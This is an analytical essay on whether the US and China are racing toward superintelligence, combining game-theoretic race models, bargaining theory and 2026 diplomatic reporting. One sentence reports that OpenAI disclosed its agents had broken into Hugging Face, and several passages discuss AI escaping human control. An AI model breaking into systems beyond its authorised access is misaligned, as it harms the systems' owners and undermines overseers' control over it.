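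Influence over information is the most plausible way a short lead could have lasting effects without a war. If a country's schools, courts and newspapers came to depend on one foreign AI system, the country might keep using it long after a better one appeared, because switching would be expensive. CNAS therefore advises Washington to offer other countries AI that is compatible with democracy and to limit the reach of authoritarian systems. But countries do switch suppliers, and a government that distrusted foreign AI could use an open-weight model or pay to develop its own.

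CNAS doubts that AGI would automatically bring dominance by any of these routes. A state would first have to find valuable tasks that AGI can do more cheaply than the alternatives, and this may be unworkable in some cases.

A faster pace would also leave less time to negotiate. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes how the century after 1925 would have gone if technology had moved ten times as fast. The United States would have dropped the atomic bomb on Hiroshima three months after starting the Manhattan Project, and the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in that crisis, thought that a decision within 24 hours would have been far riskier than the one the government reached.

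At that speed, the American nuclear monopoly would have lasted about five months, less than the six months the Soviet Union took to turn down the Baruch Plan. Forethought argues that governments can make agreements to share power after AGI only if they start before the intelligence explosion. A leader in a hurry might still dictate terms, but those terms would be less likely to last if nobody else had agreed to them.

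### Fear of a lead that nobody has yet

The prospect of a lead can change what governments do, even if the lead would never have been decisive. Frelinger and Mueller trace an all-out race towards AGI to the expectation that the first state to build it would gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. Other RAND researchers modelled states that weigh the perceived benefits of being first against the perceived risks, including war and loss of control. They conclude that states will continue to have reasons to accelerate until they have ways to coordinate, based on a shared understanding that the risks threaten everyone.

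A race can be dangerous even if a short lead would bring little benefit, as long as enough officials believe the benefit would be large, or believe that officials on the other side think so. Someone can therefore expect a dangerous race while doubting that the conquistadors are a useful precedent, rejecting Sytsma's range for f, and thinking that the nuclear monopoly achieved little.

Fear does not have to lead straight to a crash programme. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants first read intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on achieving AGI within 12 months. They then learned that a leading American company was asking for government support because it believed it had passed the threshold for AGI. The participants stressed finding out what was actually happening in both countries and deciding how the government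 should deal with AI companies. This is fairly reassuring, although participants in an exercise do not have to answer to voters or generals if they guess wrong.

CNAS divides the future into four phases: both countries are pursuing AGI, one is on the verge of it, only one has it, and both have it. But it warns that these phases may be hard to tell apart if AGI arrives gradually or unseen. A government could then act on a false belief that only its rival has AGI, or fail to notice when this is true.

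CNAS also recommends that the United States hold an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. If China gets AGI first, CNAS wants the United States to be prepared to steal or reverse-engineer it. These precautions are sensible for a country that fears being second, but Chinese officials can also read the recommendations and have the same reasons to prepare.

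## How fear of a rival's breakthrough obstructs agreement

Two governments can both prefer stopping together over racing and still race, because each fears that the other will carry on alone. How easily this happens depends on what each government expects to gain by cheating and to lose if its rival cheats. Game theorists represent these expectations as payoffs. Nobody has measured the payoffs for superintelligence, but theorists can use hypothetical ones to work out which beliefs would wreck an agreement.

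### When restraint needs trust

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum begin with the payoffs that an advocate of racing might assume, then revise them one argument at a time. They stress that the ranking of the payoffs matters much more than their size. The table shows one side's payoffs, and the other side faces the same choice.

| Outcome for one side | Advocates' view | A race is dangerous | Winning is also worth less | Cooperation is also worth more |
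|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| It races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| It holds back alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The advocates see the race as a prisoner's dilemma. If its rival holds back, a side gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If its rival races, it gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. Each side therefore races whatever it expects the other to do, and both end up with 2 when they could have had 3 by both holding back.

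Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum first cut the value of a mutual race to 1, to reflect the dangers of war and careless development. An agreement would now gain each side 2 points instead of 1, but it would be no easier to keep, because a side that cheats while the other complies still gets 4 points instead of 3. Even governments persuaded that a race would be terrible would still be tempted to cheat if they thought the harm came only when both sides raced.

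The next change cuts the value of racing alone to 3, because the winner might not gain a decisive advantage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing no longer dominates. That is strictly true, but racing is still never worse than restraint. Both choices are worth 3 if the rival holds back, while racing is worth 1 and restraint 0 if the rival races. A government with any doubt that its rival will hold back should therefore still race.

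The dilemma ends only if racing alone is worth less to a government than mutual restraint. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 3, racing alone 2.5, racing when the rival also races 1, and restraint when the rival races 0. If q is the chance that the rival holds back, restraint is worth 3q on average, while racing is worth 2.5q + (1 − q), or 1 + 1.5q. Restraint is better only if q is more than two-thirds. A government that is 60% sure that its rival will hold back would therefore race, even though it would keep the agreement if it were certain.

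Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum raise the value of mutual restraint to 5, because cooperation could also reduce the risk of war and help both sides develop AI safely. A government then needs to be only one-third sure that its rival will also hold back. Katzke and Futerman assign payoffs of 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for a mutual race and 0 for restraint alone, which imply the 11% threshold. All three examples are trust dilemmas, so we can't tell much about how much trust two governments need just from knowing that they face one.

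In every column, a government that is certain its rival will race does better to race too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not recommend this, partly because human extinction might be much worse than domination by a rival. If a mutual race were worth −1 on the advocates' view, the game would become chicken, in which each side most wants to race alone but would rather give way than have both race. Each would then try to convince the other that it will race regardless, which would make it harder to start negotiations.

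### Whether a lone racer escapes the danger

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), derives the payoffs from a few assumptions. The first country to develop AGI gets A and the other gets B. Each country chooses either a baseline pace or an accelerated one that gives less attention to risk. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of coming first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both lose c, which accounts for misuse, war between great powers and loss of control.

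By accelerating alone, a country raises its chance of coming first from 0.5 to 1 − x. This is worth

g = (0.5 − x) × (A − B)

The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if g is greater than c, and in what Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game if g is less than c. The coordination game here has the same structure as a trust dilemma. For example, if A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.25, then g is 2.

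| Outcome for one country | Cost of 1 | Cost of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep to the baseline | 6 | 6 |
| It accelerates alone | 7 | 5 |
| Both accelerate | 5 | 3 |
| It keeps to the baseline alone | 3 | 1 |

The equations also show how much a country needs to trust its rival. It should hold back only if the chance that its rival will hold back is greater than g/c, which is two-thirds when the cost c is 3 and one-tenth when c is 20. Fear of the rival still matters because a country whose rival is already accelerating incurs c whatever it does, so joining the race adds nothing to that cost.

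That is a strong assumption, and Abraham and colleagues accept that two accelerating countries might be more dangerous than one. If a second country joining the race raised the harm from 3 to 4.5, the required confidence would fall from two-thirds to one-third.

In Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's first revision, danger reduces the payoff only when both sides race, whereas in the RAND model it reduces a lone racer's payoff too. Which is more realistic depends on whether the danger comes from haste or from building such an AI at all. A country that cheats while its rival keeps the agreement has nobody close behind it, so it can slow down near the end. If haste is the main danger, this country escapes much of it and has more reason to cheat.

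### How hostility reduces safety

A developer can choose how careful to be, as well as whether to race. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out the mathematics of the safety model that Bostrom later summarised in his book. Each of n teams has a capability between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of capability minus safety wins. Its AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

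A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team does not care who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, as a government might if it expected the winner to dominate it.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. If one team cuts its safety level by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by µ. Each extra chance of winning is worth s × e, since the team would otherwise watch a rival succeed. But the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case the cut makes a disaster more likely. In equilibrium the gain and the loss are equal, so

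s = µ / (e × n)

or 1 if the formula gives more than 1. With two teams, µ at 1 and e at 1, each team chooses a safety level of one-half, and the chance of disaster is 50%. If enmity falls by half, both teams become completely safe. With five teams at full enmity, the chance of disaster rises to 80%.

How careful teams are depends on what they know. If each team knows only its own capability, the weaker ones take risks with safety. If all capabilities are public, the leader takes only the precautions that its lead over the runner-up allows. The table gives the chance of disaster at full enmity, calculated from the paper's formulas. A higher µ means capability matters more relative to what a team gains by dropping precautions.

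| Teams | µ | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 4 | 20% | 33% | 45% |

When µ is 4, public information is much more dangerous than private information. If teams know only their own capability, a reckless team wins only when all of them are weak, which is rare. If they also know each other's capabilities, the winner is reckless whenever the top two teams are close in capability, which happens more often.

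Making capabilities public sometimes lowers the risk. With two teams, µ at 1 and enmity at one-half, the risk falls from 56% to 42%. Extra teams can also lower the risk if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. With µ at 8 and full enmity, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 2.1% to 1.6%, because a weak team then has little chance of winning.

### What rivals learn about each other

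Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the best score always wins, so that near the finish even a tiny cut in safety can settle the race. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, add luck. In their model, the chance that the better performer beats its one rival is

1 / (1 + exp(−m × lead))

where m measures how decisive the contest is. If m is 2, a lead of half a unit gives a 73% chance of winning. If m is 10, the same lead gives 99%. A high m means that performance reliably determines who finishes first, and has nothing to do with how much the winner gains.

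Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public information is safer than private information unless the contest is highly decisive. In the case they plot, private information becomes safer when m, the measure of decisiveness, rises above about 6. At lower values, luck matters more, and a small cut in safety gains a state too little to be worth the danger.

The Manhattan Project shows how a contest can become more decisive. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and the United States was keeping its results secret and spending heavily. If AI research also becomes more predictable as it nears superintelligence, openness could become more dangerous just when governments most want to know how much progress their rivals have made.

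Emery-Xu and colleagues also use the missile race of the late 1950s to argue that secrecy can lead a state that thinks it is behind to take more risks. The US Air Force thought the Soviet Union might have hundreds of intercontinental missiles, and Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning them out like sausages. In 1961 Washington learned that the Soviet Union had 4, while the United States had 40. But the United States went on to build more than 1,000 by 1965, so most of its build-up came after it learned that it was ahead.

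South Africa is a more persuasive example of secrecy preventing a race. It secretly assembled six nuclear weapons between 1979 and 1990, and its neighbours, who did not know how far behind they were, did not try to match it.

A very hostile rival may also take risks even when it is far behind. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models a laggard that can deploy a technology before learning to make it safe. If the two sides are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, it waits until it has caught up with the leader. Emery-Xu and colleagues summarise the paper as finding that a larger gap increases the risk when enmity is high and reduces it when enmity is low.

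In all these models, how safely one side acts depends partly on what it thinks of the other. In an extension by Emery-Xu and colleagues, the loser's experiments can also cause disasters. At full enmity, if the loser's precautions matter as much as the winner's and neither side knows its own capability, each side's safety level can fall by half. Each side bears the full burden of its own caution, but a careless rival can still cause a disaster.

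### A promise the winner need not keep

The payoff tables assume that the sides know the stakes and that nothing changes after they choose. In *Rationalist explanations for war*, Fearon (1995) examined what can go wrong when these assumptions fail. War destroys things the two sides could have shared, so there is nearly always some settlement both would prefer to fighting. Fearon argues that rational governments may fail to reach it mainly because they have secrets they cannot credibly reveal or because they cannot credibly commit to keeping the deal.

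The war between Russia and Japan in 1904 illustrates how secrets can prevent a compromise. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win and refused to compromise. The Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at about even if it attacked at once. Japan could not correct the Russians' mistake, because they would not have believed an unsupported claim of strength, and explaining the plan of attack would have helped them defeat it.

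An AI developer with a secret breakthrough is in a similar position. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay that applies Fearon's argument to superintelligence, predicts that such secrets will matter more once developers keep their most advanced models private for longer. A government could prove that it was ahead by revealing its methods, but it might then lose its lead. If it keeps them secret, its rival may believe the two are equally advanced and reject a reasonable deal.

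The commitment problem remains even if both sides know everything. A state that expects to grow much stronger cannot credibly promise not to use its future strength. Suppose two countries are dividing benefits worth 100 a year for ten years. If they fight now, each has an even chance of taking everything, and each loses 10 in the war whoever wins. Fighting is worth 490 to each side on average, so an equal split, worth 500, is better for both.

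Now suppose that in a year's time one country will be strong enough to win a war 95% of the time. It can promise an equal split for all ten years, but after the first year it would gain by demanding more. The weaker country could then expect only 35 from fighting over the remaining 900, so it would settle for little more than that. Even if the stronger country hands over the whole first year's 100, the weaker one would get only about 135 in total. It can expect 490 from fighting now, so it does better to fight, although both countries would be better off with an equal split that they could enforce.

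Powell (2006) argues that the same mechanism operates in disputes over things that affect future bargaining power, such as the fate of Czechoslovakia in the Munich crisis. Computing power also affects future bargaining power, so a country that accepts a limit on its chips in exchange for money or trade may have less power to object if its rival later stops providing either.

Superintelligence makes the problem worse if it brings a decisive advantage. Countries usually keep treaties partly because others can punish them for breaking one, for instance by cutting off trade. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* points out that a country with a decisive strategic advantage is, by definition, beyond such punishment. Even if the leading country sincerely means to share the benefits of superintelligence, nobody could make its next government do so.

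This is a strong objection to plans in which one country wins the race and promises to be generous. It is a weaker objection to an agreement that nobody will build superintelligence, since neither side would then become overwhelmingly strong. Such an agreement depends instead on what happens if someone breaks it.

### When one breach could be the last

States often keep agreements because they expect to deal with each other again. If one cheats, the other can stop cooperating, and the cheat loses more over the following years than it gained. Fearon describes two gunslingers for whom this does not work. Each would rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. However long they expect to live in the same town, neither can rely on being able to punish a betrayal, because the betrayal may kill him.

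A country can build nuclear weapons without using them, and if it does use them, its rival can still retaliate. Hunter Ash, quoted in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, argues that building a superintelligence and using it are the same act, so a country that kept its promise not to build one would have no way to retaliate against a rival that broke the same promise.

Abraham and colleagues offer a more hopeful version, in which the countries choose again in every round until one of them develops AGI. In the earlier example, where g is 2 and c is 1, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma if they choose only once. Suppose instead that they choose repeatedly, with a 10% chance that AGI arrives in each round, and that ordinary AI earns both countries the same income until then. They agree to keep to the baseline, and each threatens to accelerate permanently if it discovers the other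 accelerating.

If a side that cheats can hide it for one round, it gets the advantage of 2 only if AGI arrives in that round. The chance of that is 10%, so the advantage is worth 0.2 on average. But cheating also starts a race, which guarantees that both sides will eventually lose 1, so it is a mistake. Cheating becomes worthwhile if the chance of AGI in each round rises above 50%, or if it can be hidden for seven rounds, because AGI has a 52% chance of arriving in that time.

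Repeated dealings between two countries can protect an agreement while AGI is some way off and cheating is soon discovered. They give less protection as AGI gets closer. If both countries expect the agreement to collapse when AGI is near, they also have less to lose by breaking it earlier.

Abraham and colleagues find that restraint is also easier to sustain if it brings substantial benefits before AGI arrives. *The IAEA Solution* models one way to arrange this, in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries with it. Either side can stop complying if the other does, so the pact can enforce itself. This works only while the laggard has something the leader wants, which may not be true once the leader has won the race.

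The RAND model probably understates the threat that secret projects pose to an agreement. In the model, a country's chance of winning depends only on the pace that it and its rival choose in the current round, so a project that has run in secret for five years has no more of a lead than one that has just begun. A real project would keep what it had learned, so a rival that discovered the breach and immediately started racing would still be years behind.

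If one undetected breach can be final, a government has to trust its rival for as long as the agreement lasts. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that it needs to be two-thirds sure its rival won't get away with a breach in that time. The yearly risk it can accept is then about 4% for a ten-year agreement, but only about 2% for a 20-year one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum acknowledge that enforcement would have to be very strong and might have to respond to quite small violations.

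Whether a state could recover from a rival's breach of an AI agreement depends on what the rival gains by cheating. Fearon himself doubts that AI could overcome a well-prepared nuclear power. If he is right, the victim would survive to retaliate, and an agreement on AI would be more like an ordinary arms treaty.

### When both sides fear losing control

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* replies to Ash and Aschenbrenner that a cheat also has to survive its own superintelligence. Let W be the value of winning with an AI that stays under control, D the harm if the winner loses control, and p the chance that this happens. If neither side builds superintelligence, both get 0. A side that builds it alone can expect

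(1 − p)W − pD

If a government races while its rival holds back, it gains W if it keeps control of superintelligence and loses D if it doesn't. When the probability of losing control, p, is greater than W/(W + D), the expected payoff from racing is negative, so the government would rather hold back as long as its rival does. This threshold is 50% if losing control is as bad as winning is good, but only 10% if it is nine times as bad. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) likewise finds that adding cumulative risks, such as misalignment and misuse, could create conditions for cooperation.

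The threshold does not depend on how bad losing the race would be, so the essay concludes that fear of losing can never turn a trust dilemma back into a prisoner's dilemma. That is correct in this model, but fear of losing still affects how much trust a government needs. Suppose that p is 20%, losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good, and both sides are equally likely to win a race.

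| How bad it is if the rival wins | Confidence needed to hold back |
|---|---|
| As bad as winning is good | 44% |
| Three times as bad | 62% |
| Nine times as bad, the same as losing control | 80% |

A government can agree that superintelligence is too dangerous to build and still build it if it is only 70% sure that its rival will hold back and thinks defeat would be as bad as extinction.

The essay also assumes that a lone builder is as likely to lose control as the winner of a race. If most of the danger comes from haste, a lone builder with plenty of time might face a risk of only 8%, which is below the 10% threshold, so cheating would again be worthwhile. This objection is weaker if making superintelligence safe takes much longer than any lead a cheat could gain, because the extra time would then make little difference.

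A government that thinks the danger is very small may not want a mutual halt. If winning is twice as good as losing is bad, and losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good, both sides prefer racing to a mutual halt when the chance of losing control is below about 2.7%. A commenter on the essay adds that individual leaders might want superintelligence quickly because it could save them from ageing and death.

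Shared fear therefore makes agreement possible only if each government believes that the other is afraid too. A government that privately thinks the danger is small can gain by sounding alarmed, because its rival may then stop. Its speeches about the danger are therefore weak evidence of what it will do. If one side thinks there is a 40% chance that the other is only pretending and will race, it can be at most 60% confident of restraint. That is below the threshold in the two-thirds example, so it would race even if both governments were sincerely afraid.

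## Whether the United States and China are in such a race

How much a government risks by holding back depends on what its rival is trying to do. In *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) describes an argument he often hears in the United States: the country must slow down before it builds AI that escapes human control, but it can't unless China does, and China won't. The argument depends on the claim that China won't slow down, yet Thompson says many people who defend American strategy this way begin by admitting they are not China experts.

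China could have ordinary reasons for refusing to slow down. Its companies want customers, and its government wants a strong AI industry that doesn't depend on foreigners. Neither goal requires believing that the first superintelligence will rule the world. Bostrom's predicament arises only if a government seeks a decisive lead or thinks its rival does. American motives should be interpreted just as carefully, because a company that talks about beating China may mostly want to beat another American company.

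### Where the story of a race comes from

In *The most dangerous fiction* (2026), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies the risks of AI at Cambridge, examines the claim that China is racing the United States to superintelligence and intends to use victory to secure lasting dominance. Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that this story is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

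Rendall and colleagues largely agree. They see neither the secrecy nor the tight control of technology that marked the nuclear arms race, and they find that China does not talk or behave in public as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first. They point out that much of the lobbying comes from American technology companies. Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, has stressed the importance of actions that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". Groups with inside knowledge and something to gain also exaggerated foreign threats in past arms races, though some probably believed what they said. Chinese observers have noticed the lobbying. The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance at Fudan University in Shanghai noted that Anthropic released its *2028* paper on 14 May, while Trump and Xi were meeting.

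American companies can profit from a Chinese threat even if it is real, so the motives of the people who warn of it don't show whether they are right. The conduct of Chinese companies is better evidence for Ó hÉigeartaigh's view. They have published the weights of many of their best models, which lets American rivals run and study them, and *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) describes Beijing as courting the rest of the world with open-source AI. A government that expected the best model to decide who ruled the world would probably keep that model from its rivals. But publishing weights also suits a country that is behind, because it has fewer secrets to protect, and Beijing could end the practice if Chinese models took the lead.

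### Beijing's plans for AI

China's ambition to lead in AI predates the current American talk of a race. In 2017 the Chinese government set a goal of making the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Its current five-year plan extends AI Plus, a programme to spread AI through industry and public administration. Metacast's *China's Not the Problem. We Are* repeats the usual contrast that Americans pursue AGI while China uses AI for practical problems such as labour shortages.

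Some Party writing fits that contrast well. *As AI Grows Stronger, What Do We Need More?* (Yang, 2026), an essay in the Party journal *Red Flag Manuscript*, calls AI a new tool of production with no consciousness or values of its own, and warns that panic about machines replacing people could lead to strategic mistakes. It counts China's electricity supply, data and millions of manufacturers as strengths, and its reliance on foreign chips for training as a weakness. Yang also thinks the global contest is moving from the size of models to their use in industry, where China is strong. This view is much closer to Ding's account of national power than to Bostrom's.

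Other official writers care more about the frontier. *Let AI Run Fast and Steadily* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper, describes AI as increasingly a "winner takes all" contest. Chen and Li want China to seize the commanding heights, because a country that falls a step behind may lose the initiative. Their explanation is that users become locked in to whichever system is established first, so their argument differs from Bostrom's, although the conclusion sounds similar. Microsoft Windows won a market in much the same way, and this did not give Microsoft power over governments.

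### Laboratories that want AI to improve itself

It has become harder to argue that American companies pursue superintelligence while Chinese companies focus on practical uses of AI. NBC News reported in October 2025 that Alibaba had publicly embraced both AGI and superintelligence (CSET, *China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence*, 2025). A year later, other Chinese companies were discussing how AI might improve itself. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, wants its next model to be "fully self-training". Tencent's chief AI scientist called recursive self-improvement, in which each AI system helps to build a better one, "a very plain idea".

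jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies now take AGI seriously but not superintelligence. If that is right, they may expect AI to speed up its own development without expecting it to leave human abilities far behind. They would then accept the beginning of Bostrom's argument but see no reason to expect a decisive prize.

Their statements are also weak evidence about the Chinese government, because a company has its own reasons to build the best model. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher who expects AI to match his own programming within a year. Liu keeps working because he thinks other companies would build such systems anyway, and writes that he has "no choice but to join the cruel arms race, too". He is thinking of rival companies and fears losing his career. But he also writes that he especially does not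 want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI, so commercial pressure and distrust of Americans can both motivate the same person to keep building it.

Being behind may also make the dangers seem remote. Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, reports that Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to run into the risks that Americans were debating. Xu suggested that Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace".

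### The warning in *Qiushi*

On 16 November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's journal of theory, published an article on the dangers of advanced AI. According to jacquesthibs's summary, it warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival.

Analysts disagree about how much the article matters. Matt Sheehan, an American expert on Chinese AI policy, calls it the strongest language about a threat to humanity's existence in such an authoritative outlet. Others may read it as the journal's own opinion, and jacquesthibs notes that it does not call for slowing down. The translation of *zhineng baofa* is also uncertain. Some Chinese readers take it more loosely to mean an "intelligence burst", which does not necessarily mean that AI improves itself at a growing rate.

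The article followed other Chinese statements about the risks of AI. In January the *People's Daily* printed *Why the World Is Watching Superintelligence* (Peng and Zeng, 2026), a conversation between one of its commentators and a leading Chinese expert on AI safety. In July Xi told the World Artificial Intelligence Conference that AI must always stay under human control. Two days later, *Let the Swift Horse of AI Run Fast and Steadily* (2026), on *Qiushi*'s website, described the risks mainly as biased algorithms, narrow sources of information and misuse of data. Then OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. In *Who Takes the Blame If AI Gets Out of Control?*, on the same website, Zhong (2026) wrote that more and more people saw loss of control as a real danger, and blamed American policy for giving too little attention to safety. Zhong also insisted that the answer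 was not to stop developing AI.

Other officials have different worries. *AI Armageddon Looks Different From China* (Thorbecke, 2026) describes a September essay by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, who put threats to social stability first and cyberattacks second and did not mention human extinction. At the time, Beijing was dismissing Silicon Valley's warnings as "fearmongering". On 1 December, two weeks after the *Qiushi* article, the *People's Daily* published *Speed Up the Building of Safe and Controllable AI* (Zhang Hongshi, 2026), an essay by the head of a provincial academy. It lists loss of control alongside deepfakes and misused data but does not mention an intelligence explosion. One essay is weak evidence, but it suggests that the November warning had not become the standard Party line.

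Even if Sheehan reads the article correctly, it is poor evidence that China is racing. Its warning is about an AI that escapes everyone's control, and belief in that danger is the belief most likely to turn a prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma. A leader who accepted the warning might also conclude that a controlled superintelligence would be very valuable, but that argument is not part of the warning as reported.

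### What winning means in Washington

American officials talk about winning far more openly than Chinese officials do. Rendall and colleagues quote Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and the AI Action Plan has *Winning the Race* in its title. Cai Cuihong, a scholar quoted by the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, argues that three successive administrations have all assumed that China is America's most important strategic competitor in AI.

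The prize is less clear. Trump, in a clip used by Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026), calls AI perhaps the biggest thing ever, bigger than the internet, and says the United States is far ahead. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) describes a theory in Washington about beating China to superhuman intelligence, but also quotes a definition of winning in which "the whole world consolidates around the American tech stack". Winning in that sense means selling American chips, models and cloud services everywhere, whereas a country trying to reach superintelligence first may not want to sell any of them to its rival.

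The two aims conflict most directly over chips. The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in 2022. If the government were bent on a decisive lead, it would keep these controls tight, because its lead in computing power is the hardest for China to erase. In practice it has gone back and forth:

- In December 2025 the Trump administration moved to let Nvidia sell China its powerful H200 chips under certain conditions.
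- In May 2026 the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, acknowledged that Trump had said China could buy certain chips. But he thought it would be "dumb" to sell such technology to a country that could copy it and leap ahead.
- In September the licensed chips were still not moving, according to Stan (2026), in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*.
- In November, just before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the United States tightened its restrictions again.

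Rendall and colleagues take the earlier loosening as evidence that Washington has not consistently acted as if it were in a race. The November tightening weakens their case but does not refute it, because a government can also restrict chips for ordinary military reasons or to gain leverage in trade talks. The reversals look most like the result of a divided government, in which some officials want to sell American technology to everyone and others want to deny the best of it to China.

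Safety can suffer whichever group prevails. Rendall and colleagues note that the administration cites the risk of losing ground to competitors when it argues against regulation, and that argument works just as well if the competition is only for market share.

### From Beijing to Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026. At the first meeting, in Beijing in May, they talked about guardrails for AI, but Stan reports that they signed nothing.

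Roytburg reports that officials from the two countries discussed guardrails before Trump and Xi met again in Washington on 24 September, even though Trump was rejecting guardrails in public. *‘Under human control’* (2026), in The Business Times, reports that Xi urged safeguards at the summit and Trump resisted curbs. They did agree to keep talking, and the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, adds that the dialogue would cover the technology's risks and benefits, and that the two countries would open a channel for dealing with AI incidents.

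According to a White House statement reported in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The term in the dialogue's name therefore includes the AI that people already have, and an official who talks about cooperating on super intelligence may not mean superintelligence in Bostrom's sense.

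The third meeting took place in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders, and lasted about an hour. Guangming Online's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) carries the official Chinese account, written by the state news agency Xinhua. For the American side we have remarks by Trump and his treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, some quoted by jacquesthibs and others taken from Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) and BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

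| Subject | Official Chinese account | American statements |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Xi called for coordination against AI's security risks and for AI to remain under human control | Trump said the next day that the two would "do some joint guardrails" |
| Regulation | Not mentioned | Trump warned that it could hamper innovation |
| Super intelligence | Trump called for more cooperation on it, along with farm products and energy | Trump said the leaders had discussed it but not defined it |
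| Military use | Not mentioned | Bessent said they agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions |

In the Chinese account, Xi still says "artificial intelligence" and only Trump uses the new term. The only agreement it records is to draw up an action plan for relations in general. It does not confirm the joint guardrails or mention the Super Intelligence Dialogue, although the deadline for the dialogue to meet had arrived. The point about military decisions extends a 2024 agreement between President Biden and Xi that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

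By the end of November, the two governments had agreed to talk, to warn each other of incidents and, if the American statements are right, to adopt guardrails that neither had described. They had published no limit on how capable AI may become or how fast companies may develop it, and no way for either government to check what the other was doing. They still disagreed about chips. In *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, Ng (2026) quotes a consultant who thought both sides might start with easier matters such as farm trade, because early results could build trust. Trump and Xi expected to meet again in Miami in December.

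### What the two governments seem to believe

Both governments plainly believe that leading in AI will make a country richer and stronger. Neither has said that it expects the first superintelligence to give one country control of the world, but this silence is weak evidence, because a government planning to dominate the world would be unlikely to announce it. Their policies are better evidence. China lets its companies give away strong models, and the United States has bargained over the chips it would need to hoard for such a plan. Industrial rivalry explains both policies better than a bid for dominance does.

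On this evidence, several companies are racing to build AGI. The United States and China are competing to have the stronger AI industry, but they do not appear to be racing for a decisive advantage. It is therefore not yet clear that their governments hold the beliefs that Bostrom's argument assumes they hold. Some of the harm he expected has still occurred, since both governments resist calls to slow down.

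### How talk could start a race

Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if the American story takes hold. A small change in belief could be enough to make racing seem the better choice. Suppose an American official sees a 30% chance that Beijing is secretly seeking a decisive lead, and Chinese companies then announce that they are working on self-improving AI. The official thinks such announcements were 90% likely if Beijing has a secret plan and 60% likely if the companies are only competing for customers. The official should now see about a 39% chance of a secret plan, which lowers confidence that China will hold back from 70% to 61%. If the official needed to be two-thirds sure of China's restraint before holding back too, as in one of the earlier examples, racing now looks better.

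A Chinese official can reason the same way about American speeches, and has many to draw on. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a report that urges the United States to prepare drills in response to China's AI development. The official who wrote the report had left government, but that might not reassure a worried reader in Beijing. Even American calls for caution can worry Beijing, which tends to see them as attempts to hold China back.

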